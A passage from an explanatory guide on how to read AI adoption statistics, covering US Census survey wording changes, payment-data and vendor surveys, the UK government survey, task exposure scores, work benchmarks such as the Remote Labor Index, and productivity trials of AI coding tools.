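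The old wording left out a good deal of AI use. EIG's examples are a firm that uses AI to write marketing material or to organise its tax records. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the payments company Ramp, adds that a software firm might not know how to answer a question about "goods or services". Ramp publishes its own adoption index, with much higher figures, so it has an interest in showing that the Bureau's count was too low, but the Bureau changed the wording for similar reasons.

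In the invented economy, suppose the firm of 910 people uses AI only for marketing and accounts. It answers "no" to the old question, so adoption is 10% by firms and 1% by employment. It answers "yes" to the new question, which raises the figures to 20% and 92% even though nobody has changed how they work. A chart that joins the old American series to the new one would show adoption rising by 7 points in about two months, but most of that rise comes from the new wording.

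Since the change, the series has risen overall. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The full series appears in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a data page from the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied. It runs from 17.3% in the two weeks to 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, a rise of 7.3 points in 46 weeks on one unchanged question. Individual readings fluctuate. Adoption went from 18.9% in late January to 17.5% two weeks later, so comparing only those two surveys would miss the overall rise.

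The Bureau then reworded the question again because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that since 19 October the survey has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was previously called AI.

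In the first survey after the change, the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose at the same time from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9%. Among firms that answered "yes" or "no", the share answering "yes" rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The new name may have confused people, but the Bureau has not explained the change, and one survey is not enough to tell. The newest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 25.0%. It belongs to a third series, so it is safest to quote it with its date and the wording of the question.

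### The decline of late 2025

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart based on the Census survey, titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Among firms with 250 or more employees, adoption had fallen from about 14% in July to about 12%. In November, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the employment-weighted rate at 11%, down one percentage point, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy".

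Both accounts reported the data correctly, but later figures suggest the opposite. Willison's updated chart, which uses the new question, shows AI use at large firms at around 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% by early October, with steady rises at firms of every size. The increase from 12% to 30% is largely due to the change in wording and is weak evidence of growth, but the increase from 30% to 40.7% does show growth because the question stayed the same.

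It is unclear whether there was a dip at all in 2025. Large firms were about 2.2% of the Census responses in late 2025, or roughly 440 firms per survey. With a simple random sample of that size, a figure of 12% has a margin of error of about three points. Apollo's chart averaged six surveys at a time, which narrows the margin to a little over one point. A two-point fall was therefore close to the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. Large firms may really have cut back on AI in production for a few months, but the Bureau has stopped asking the old question, so this will probably remain unresolved.

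The mistake was drawing a broad conclusion from a narrow measure. The 11% in Mint covered only AI used in producing goods and services. Within weeks, the Census Bureau's broader question gave an employment-weighted figure of 32%, which means that most of the use at larger employers had been in functions the old question did not cover. The worker survey also conflicted with the reported decline. Allen notes that work use of generative AI grew faster in the quarter to November 2025 than in any earlier quarter of that survey. A reader who had checked a second source with a different denominator would have seen the conflict and had reason to wait before accepting the conclusion.

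### Payments and vendors' surveys

Payment records avoid the problems of self-reporting. Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product or service during the month, and its figure for September 2026 was 55.9%, more than twice the Census rate. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the two. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses, but all of them are its own customers, and a firm that runs its spending through a new financial platform may well be quicker to buy other new software. The records miss free tools and anything a firm buys another way, which makes the figure too low, but they also include subscriptions that nobody uses, which makes it too high. The direction of the total error is therefore uncertain.

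Card records from Capital on Tap, which provides credit cards to small businesses in Britain, show that 12.8% of the businesses in its data paid for AI tools in 2026, up from 1.1% in 2023, according to TechRadar's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic*. The article applies these figures to UK small and medium businesses in general, while Capital on Tap's chief executive refers more carefully to "the small businesses in our data". Average spending was £75.60 a quarter, or about £25 a month, enough for one or two individual subscriptions. The difference between 12.8% and 55.9% does not establish a gap between Britain and America, because the two companies have different kinds of customers.

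Surveys by software companies tend to find the highest AI use. TechRadar's *UK SMBs are now using more AI than their American counterparts* cites a report by Intuit, which makes the QuickBooks accounting program, that 88% of UK small businesses use AI regularly and 48% use it daily. If Intuit's and Capital on Tap's figures both held for the same businesses, only about one regular user in seven would be paying for AI. That is possible, since many AI features are free or included in other software, but it is at least as likely that Intuit's respondents are unusually keen on digital tools.

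In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents report regular AI use in at least one part of their organisation. The survey has a similar difficulty, because 36% of its 1,719 respondents, who come from 97 countries, work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. It therefore provides some evidence about large organisations but very little about small shops.

### The British government's survey

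The UK government published the second round of its business survey on AI in October 2026. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses, held between 7 January and 21 April 2026, and 50 longer follow-up interviews. The telephone interviews ended about six months before publication, so the claim that "32% of UK businesses now use AI" is already slightly out of date.

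The 32% is the share of businesses that used at least one AI technology. The first round, which the consultancy Technopolis carried out with IFF Research between February and May 2025, found 16% using AI, another 5% planning to adopt it and 80% doing neither. Chance cannot explain the doubling, because each round sampled about 3,500 businesses and had a margin of error of under two points. Some of the rise could come from businesses newly noticing AI in software they already had, but a great many would have to have done so to explain all of it.

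AI use varies widely around the average. ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026), an article that presents the survey alongside a business lobby's forecast, gives 52% for larger firms and 61% for information and communication. It also reports that just 14% rated AI as highly or critically important to the way they operate, but does not make clear whether this is a share of all businesses or only of those that use AI. If it is a share of all businesses, about 44% of adopters rate AI that highly. If it is a share of adopters, between 4% and 5% of all businesses do. A writer who wants to use the figure to measure reliance on AI first has to find out which businesses the percentage covers.

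The US Census rate for the same months was much lower, between 17.5% and 19.8%, but the British and American figures may not be comparable. The British interviewers asked by telephone about use of any AI technology, while the Census Bureau asks on a form about the last two weeks. These differences can easily outweigh a real difference between countries. Worker surveys, which used comparable questions, are the better guide to which country uses AI more, and they put the US ahead. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, cites research in which 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, against around 36% in the UK.

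### How deep the use goes

All the figures so far count a person who tried a chatbot once in the period the same as one who depends on it all day. The Real-Time Population Survey separates them to some extent. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had done so at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. Another survey that Allen cites puts daily use at 33%, but only among workers who use generative AI. A third of 41% is about 13% of all workers, so the two surveys roughly agree.

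Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Of the American firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

The most detailed evidence on depth comes from two indexes that the researchers behind the Real-Time Population Survey released in September 2026. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column that first appeared on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's website, explains the method. The researchers asked workers their occupation and showed them its ten most important tasks in O\*NET, the federal occupational catalogue. Workers marked the tasks they perform, and those who use AI at work then marked the tasks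 it regularly helps them complete. Nearly 14,000 workers took part between August 2025 and May 2026.

The occupation index is the share of workers in an occupation who use AI for their jobs. The task index is the share of people doing a task who use AI for it.

| Share using AI | Occupations that reach it | Tasks that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
| More than 50% | 40% | Fewer than 3% |
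| More than 70% | 16% | None |

The two columns differ so much because colleagues use AI for different things. If ten people in an office all perform the same ten tasks, and each uses AI for a single, different task, adoption is 100% for the occupation but 10% for each task. The occupations with the highest adoption seem to follow a similar pattern. Among computer and information research scientists, 87.3% use AI, but the highest figure for any one task, reading documents to gather technical information, is 61.3%. Animal caretakers (5.3%) and receptionists (7.6%) are at the low end, and nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients.

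The column sums this up as widespread but shallow use, which is a fair summary of the numbers, with some limits. A worker who saves five minutes on a report each month and one who hands over the whole report both mark the same box, so the index cannot measure reliance. It also omits tasks outside the ten on the screen. The figures pool nine months in which use was rising, so the indexes probably understate use at the end of 2026 by a few points. The share of workers using AI for their jobs reached 45% by May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024.

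Many financial firms use AI agents, meaning systems that carry out several steps on their own, but few give them broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of a survey by two UK regulators, reports that 86% of 196 financial firms use AI and 80% deploy agents, but only 2% have deployed agents with broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that most firms let software approve loans unsupervised. Use is also concentrated in a few firms, with ten accounting for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those the firms consider most consequential.

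### What the providers can see

AI companies know more about what people type into their products than any survey can show. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of their logs, in which software sorted conversations by subject so that researchers did not have to read them.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, covers OpenAI's consumer product up to July 2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users who sent some 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Over the previous year, messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. The number of messages about work also grew, but more slowly, so their share fell from 47% to under 30%.

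Anthropic's first large study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), by Handa and colleagues, matched conversations with the company's chatbot Claude to the tasks in O\*NET. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the use. In about 36% of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks.

That last figure counts a task when enough conversations resemble it. Readers often misread it as showing that a quarter of the work in those occupations involves AI, or that most people in them use it. The denominator is a list of tasks, and the logs don't record people who do those tasks without AI. The worker survey's task index includes those people, which is why its results are so much lower.

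Logs also don't record the user's occupation, a limitation noted in the worker survey, so a student who asks for help with a programming exercise looks the same as a professional programmer. Programming was a large part of Claude use in one study and a small part of ChatGPT use in the other, because the products attract different people. Either study alone would have given a misleading picture of what people use AI for. The OpenAI study also left out business accounts, where much office work takes place, and both studies are old for this subject. Such studies are most useful for tracking how use of one product changes over time.

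### Lists of government systems

Most American federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. These inventories are among the few public sources that record whether a project is in development or on order, being piloted, deployed, or retired. The military and the intelligence agencies do not list their uses individually, so the inventories omit some of the uses that people worry about most.

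The stage matters because totals count all four stages together. For example, a hypothetical department might have 200 entries, of which 70 are in development, 50 are pilots, 60 are deployed and 20 are retired. The department could say in a press release that it "has 200 uses of AI", when only 60 are in ordinary operation. If next year's inventory has 40 more entries, all in development, the total will have grown by 20% with no increase in deployment.

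Even the 60 may differ widely in scale. One may be a chatbot open to all staff, and another a program that two scientists use to count seals in aerial photographs. A reader needs the agency's own usage figures or an audit to learn how much staff use either one and how well it works.

The inventory is more useful when someone follows the same entries from one year to the next. Suppose that a year later the invented department has deployed 15 of its 50 pilots, retired 10 and kept 25 as pilots. Its deployment rate for that year is 30%. A minister who counts every pilot as a future saving assumes that all of them will be deployed.

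## Comparing what AI could do with what people use it for

Surveys and logs show how much people use AI now, but many policy arguments depend on how much more they could use it. Researchers estimate this potential use with exposure scores. Comparing a task's exposure score with its usage data shows where AI might help but people aren't using it. The comparison depends on the accuracy of both measures, and exposure scores involve much more judgement than their numerical precision suggests.

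### How an exposure score is made

The usual method comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The method has four steps.

1. List the tasks in each job. The federal catalogue O\*NET supplied 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations.
2. Rate each task. The rater decides whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. The answer is "no", "yes, with a chatbot alone" or "yes, but only with extra software that someone could build around the model".
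3. Turn the answers into numbers. "No" counts as 0 and "yes, with a chatbot alone" as 1. Tasks that need extra software count as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the version of the score.
4. Average the numbers over each occupation's tasks, then count the occupations, or the people who work in them, above some level.

An invented occupation has ten equally weighted tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for two tasks, and with extra software AI could do the same for four more. AI can't help with the other four. The occupation's exposure is 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on whether the number chosen in step 3 gives the four software tasks zero, half or full weight.

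The weight given to tasks that need extra software has a large effect on the real results. Based on the same human ratings, 2.3% of occupations have at least half their tasks exposed if tasks that need software beyond the chatbot get no weight, 21.6% if they get half weight, and 47.3% if they get full weight. In the shorter version in *Science*, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, the share of jobs with over half their tasks affected rises from 1.8% to just over 46% once current and likely future software is included.

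The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew language models well but had not worked in most of the occupations they rated. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and it agreed with the humans 80.8% of the time on whether a chatbot alone would be enough. Because GPT-4 and the humans each answered "yes" for only about 15% of tasks, they would have agreed about 75% of the time if both had given that share of "yes" answers at random. The ratings match more closely when they fully count what added software could do, and more closely still when averaged over whole occupations.

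A task can pass this test and still be a poor candidate for AI. The raters marked "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed. Before handing that task to AI, a doctor's practice would need an affordable system connected to its patient records. The practice would also have to know how often the system makes mistakes and pay someone to catch them. The law would have to allow it, and the doctors would have to be willing. The score includes none of this, except where a rater happened to allow for checking time. It also doesn't distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that technical feasibility guarantees neither higher productivity nor automation, and they don't predict when anyone will adopt the technology.

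### From 47% of jobs at risk to 9%

Older estimates of jobs at risk moved just as far when the method changed. In the fall from 47% to 9% that Rinehart cites, the first figure comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes their method. Frey and Osborne judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then fitted a statistical model to nine traits, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations.

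Rinehart credits the 9% figure to PwC, but it is better known from a 2016 OECD working paper by the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn. They started from Frey and Osborne's ratings but applied them to the tasks individual workers reported doing, which vary a good deal within an occupation.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a job counts as "at risk" when its probability of automation is above 70%, and 100 people work as records clerks, an occupation rated at 72%. Rating the occupation as a whole puts all 100 jobs at risk. Now suppose 40 of the clerks only do data entry, so their jobs are rated at 90%, while the other 60 also deal with the public, so theirs are rated at 60%. The average is still 72%, but rating the jobs separately puts only 40 at risk, even though the technology is the same.

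Frey and Osborne's 47% is a share of employment and concerns the automation of whole jobs. It is easy to confuse with the 47.3% from Eloundou and colleagues, which is a share of occupations and concerns tasks that AI could speed up.

### Giving the rater some evidence

Many recent studies use a language model to do the rating, which adds another source of variation. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had models rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in a newer edition of O\*NET. When they changed only the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, more than 20% of the ratings changed. The HELP staff's estimate of 97 million jobs and the Tony Blair Institute's estimate of time savings in the British public sector both started from a language model's ratings of O\*NET tasks.

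Mouchel and colleagues propose requiring the model to base its ratings on evidence. Before each rating, their system retrieves relevant material from about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts and adds survey data on working conditions, such as how much the job depends on meeting people face to face. With this material, changing the model's temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of the ratings. The model also put more tasks in the "no exposure" class than GPT-4 had in 2023.

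Stable ratings can still be wrong, so the researchers looked for other signs of quality. Five people compared ratings made with and without evidence in 200 cases where the two differed, and the majority preferred the evidence-based rating in 70.1% of them. All five had co-written the paper or belonged to the same research group, though they did not see the reasoning behind either rating. The evidence-based scores also had correlations with real use of Claude that were 3.5 to 9.2% higher. These higher correlations are weaker evidence of quality than they appear, because many of the news articles describe places where AI is already in use. A score based on those articles would probably match usage more closely even if it were no better at measuring potential.

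Each rating in the proposal comes with its sources and reasoning, which is the proposal's most useful feature for checking a claim. Someone who doubts that AI could halve the time a particular task takes can read the model's reasoning for that rating.

### Potential and use, task by task

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate potential in more detail and then compare it with usage. They have a language model act as a worker, break a task into steps and estimate how long each step takes with and without a chatbot. They do this three times per task and take the median time saving.

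Working through the steps often lowers the estimate. For taking dinner reservations at a restaurant, an older kind of rating put the time saved at 80 to 100%. The simulation put it at 0 to 25%, partly because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's systems can do little more than draft messages. Across occupations, the simulation finds that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of the tasks in 46.6% of them, against 68.7% with the older kind of rating. (The abstract rounds the first figure to 47%, which gives writers a third unrelated 47% to mix up.)

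The researchers then checked which tasks appear in Anthropic's data on Claude. They counted a task as used if it made up at least 0.0025% of work-related traffic on the Claude website.

| | AI could save at least 25% of the time | AI could save less than 25% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Claude use | 1,478 | 539 | 2,017 |
| Little or no Claude use | 5,681 | – | – |
| Total | 7,159 | – | – |

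Of the 2,017 tasks in the table with some use, 1,478 (73.3%) are tasks where AI could save a good deal of time. Of the 7,159 tasks where AI could save a good deal of time, 5,681 (79.4%) have little or no use. These percentages are compatible because the first is a share of the tasks people use Claude for, and the second is a share of the tasks they could use it for.

Both figures count tasks, so neither supports a claim about hours or conversations. A task that takes five minutes a week counts as much as one that fills every afternoon, so the figures don't show that nearly 80% of AI's potential is going unused. Some of the 5,681 tasks may be common on ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. The threshold is a share of all traffic, so a task that only a few hundred specialists perform could fall below it even if all of them used Claude for it. The potential is itself a language model's estimate of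 how useful language models are.

The simulation also records why AI would save little time on some tasks. The most common reason is that the work is physical. Other tasks need live interaction or constant monitoring. Apart from these limits of chatbots, the main obstacles are privacy rules and company systems that a chatbot cannot access.

### Between "could" and "does"

In March 2026 Anthropic combined potential and use in a measure called observed exposure. Anthropic starts with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible and keeps those with enough work-related use of Claude. A task counts in full if Claude does it automatically and half if Claude only assists a person. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to those that take more time.

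AI could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there is 33%. Programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Observed exposure is zero for 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, because their tasks hardly appear in the data. Some tasks that AI could in theory help with are also missing. For example, Anthropic had not seen Claude handle drug refills.

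The gap between 94% and 33% overstates how much potential is unused, because observed exposure gives only half weight to tasks where people use AI as an assistant. If AI could help with every task in a job, and everyone in the job used Claude for every task but only as an assistant, observed exposure would be 50%, and half the job's potential would seem unused. This explains part of the gap in computer work. Observed exposure also leaves out the use of other companies' products, which makes the gap look even larger.

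*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) argues that a two-way comparison is too simple and separates what AI can technically do, what existing tools make possible and what workers use. For example, a model may be able to check a building contract before any company sells a tool that architects can run on their own files. Low use would then have a different explanation than if the tool had been on every architect's computer for a year.

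The distinction is useful but can be hard to apply. Lee and colleagues class the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues as a measure of available tools, but those ratings include software that someone could build and perhaps nobody had. They also cite a better measure of availability, which matches more than 13,000 finished AI products to the skills that occupations need.

They add a category, delegated use, for tasks that people have built into an automatic routine. To measure it, they collected roughly 888,000 "skill files", which are written instructions for an AI agent on how to do a particular job, from the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared the files' descriptions with O\*NET's task descriptions to see which occupations' tasks they resemble. Delegated use measured this way follows technical capability more closely than it follows everyday chatbot use. But among occupations that require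 at least a master's degree, delegation falls as pay rises, and the availability of tools does not explain the decline.

A skill file is better evidence of commitment than a single chatbot question because someone took the trouble to write it. But it doesn't show that anyone runs the routine, or that the writer works in the occupation the routine resembles. People who publish code on GitHub are also unusually technical, so a lawyer's private routine would not appear in the data.

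### Tests on paid work

Some newer tests have AI attempt actual work, rather than relying on ratings or simulations of what it could do. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. AI agents get the client's brief and files, and human judges compare the agents' work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good.

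The best score was 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's model Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder and the newsletter Import AI (2026) both give the top score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. A customer could use the same set-up, so 15.8% is a fair measure of what was possible in July, but the rise from 2.5% is a less reliable measure of how fast the models themselves improved.

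AI scores much higher on OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) than on the RLI. GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and no paying client is involved. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the best model in February 2026 won or tied on 74% of tasks. The top score on the RLI that month was 4%. A writer could truthfully have said that AI matched or beat professionals on about three-quarters of tasks, or that it failed on 96% of freelance projects. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit language models, while the RLI leans towards visual work and its projects take people 29 hours on average. Neither score covers models released since.

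Both tests measure capability. Clients paid people for the RLI projects, but nobody has bought the AI's versions. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes with everything needed to complete it, and the AI gets one set of instructions and submits one result. In an office, a worker has to find out what the client wants, search through untidy files and follow company policy. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people will delegate and check more of their work, but that AI still won't be able to do whole jobs.

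The RLI figures also allow a rough check on cost. The average project was worth about $600. If 15.8% of attempts succeed, a client who pays for every attempt breaks even at about $95 per attempt (15.8% of $600). The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and if every attempt cost that much, each success would cost about $950. Most attempts probably cost less, and a sensible client would try AI only on projects it was likely to complete. But that client would also have to pay someone to find the good results, because software can't yet do this reliably. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

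### From exposed hours to hours saved

A claim about savings needs a separate number for each step between what AI could do and what people use it for. Suppose an organisation's staff work 1,000 hours a week in total.

| Step | Share | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on exposed tasks | 40% of all hours | 400 |
| Hours where AI is worth the cost and trouble | 50% of those | 200 |
| Hours where staff use it | 30% of those | 60 |
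| Time saved | 25% of those | 15 |

The organisation saves 15 hours, or 1.5% of its working time. Someone who quoted the 40% as the saving would overstate it by a factor of almost 27. Even if staff used AI wherever it was worth using, the saving would be 5%.

Each share has to apply to the hours left by the step before. The 30% is a share of worthwhile hours, so it can't be taken from a survey showing that 30% of firms use AI. Small errors compound. The true saving is about 0.5% if all four shares should be a quarter lower, and about 3.7% if they should all be a quarter higher. When a published estimate starts with exposure and ends with one precise figure, the reader needs to find out which of these steps were measured and which, if any, were assumed.

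### Two readings of unused potential

Low use may mean that obstacles are keeping people from using AI for tasks it could do. The obstacles in the simulation by Wan and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. So is the drop in delegation among highly paid professionals, who may have tasks that are hard to specify in advance or enough authority to resist a new routine. The ratings may also overstate AI's potential. When Wan and colleagues replaced general ratings with step-by-step estimates, the number of highly exposed occupations fell by nearly a third.

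The other reading is that use has not yet caught up with what AI could do. Wan and colleagues lean this way, noting that earlier technologies with many uses spread gradually. Anthropic writes that observed use "will grow to cover" what is theoretically possible. This is an aspiration from a company that sells the product, though use has been rising. Mouchel and colleagues claim only that usage data can badly understate what AI can do in sectors where organisations are slow to adopt it.

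The two readings are compatible because some barriers are temporary. A clinic with the money can connect an AI system to its records within months, but a law requiring a doctor's signature may last for decades, and patients may still want the signature after the law changes. Anyone who predicts that unused potential will turn into use should therefore name the barrier and explain why it will fall. One way to test the prediction is to look at places where the barrier is already gone. If clinics with connected systems start using AI for drug refills and other clinics do not, the missing connection was probably what held them back. If use stays low in both, something else is limiting it.

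The size of the gap is a poor guide to which reading is right, because what AI could do changes along with what people use it for. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues date from 2023, and raters who tested newer systems would mark some tasks differently. Suppose AI could help with 40% of tasks in one year and people use it for 10%, and two years later the figures are 60% and 20%. Use has doubled, but the gap has grown from 30 points to 40.

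## Checking whether use has changed output or jobs

Proof that people use AI is not enough to show that it has raised output or cut jobs. An employee also has to save time on a task and do more work with it. The firm then has to sell the extra work, get more output per paid hour, and change the number of people it employs. The claim can fail at any of these steps.

| Link | What would show it | Where it can fail |
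|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | A trial that allows AI for some tasks and forbids it for others | Checking and correcting use up the time |
| More work done | Records of finished work per person | The time goes to unimportant tasks, or the next stage can't keep up |
| More output sold | Sales, downloads, people served | Nobody wants the extra output |
| Higher productivity | Output per hour across the whole firm | The gain is too small to notice, or new costs offset it |
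| Changed employment | Payrolls, compared with similar jobs that AI affects less | The firm sells more and keeps its staff, or something else moves jobs at the same time |

A productivity gain doesn't show whether jobs will grow or shrink without knowing how much more customers will buy. If output per worker rises by 10%, a firm that sells 4% more needs about 5% fewer workers (1.04 ÷ 1.10), while a firm that sells 20% more needs about 9% more workers.

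### Time saved on a task

The best evidence on the early links comes from software, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record what they do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI had made them faster, misjudging its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

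The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025, though writers still quote it as if it described AI in general. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for those ten (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

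The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. If a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 15%. If she keeps those three out of the experiment, it will show no saving. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some developers.

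Earlier trials avoided this problem by giving only a random group of developers access to AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three such experiments, run by companies on 4,867 developers. Those who used an early coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

Even a correct figure for time saved can overstate the benefit. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), seven of its technical staff appeared to do their AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. METR treats this as a soft upper limit, because people take on tasks with AI that they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten hasn't saved nine hours if she would never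 have spent ten hours on it.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable their work had become. The median answers were 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. These are opinions from a group that METR recruited partly through its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more. In the two cases where it could see public results of the work, it concluded that the person had overstated the gain.

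### From written code to software that people use

Time saved matters to a firm only if it leads to more finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025. He wanted to double productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to the product.

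The company reached the target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed over those months, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate from this comparison is 1.46 times as much output. A small part of the rise came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up over months of use.

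The 1.46 figure is less certain than it looks because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and busy developers would produce more AI-written code in any case. Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted, estimate an average effect of roughly 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with no limits on how much AI its developers could use.

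Everyone knew the target, but developers do not seem to have met it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. However, each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but slower damage to the code might not show up in that figure. He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

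In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers from one year earlier, before many people had access to the same AI coding tools. With all three generations of these tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more code changes, worked on 50% more projects and issued 30% more releases (finished versions for others to use). At those rates, a developer who used to make 100 changes and 10 releases would now make 280 changes and 13 releases.

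The researchers explain the drop by bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and prepare the release, and extra code is of little use until they have. In economic terms, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how much this matters:

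Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is the most that extra code can add unless people also do more. The limit would change if AI took over some of the checking, as it partly did at the company with the doubling target.

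A count of releases could understate the gain, because each release may contain more than it used to. So Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where a gain would appear as lower costs rather than more downloads.

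### Profit, and what executives expect

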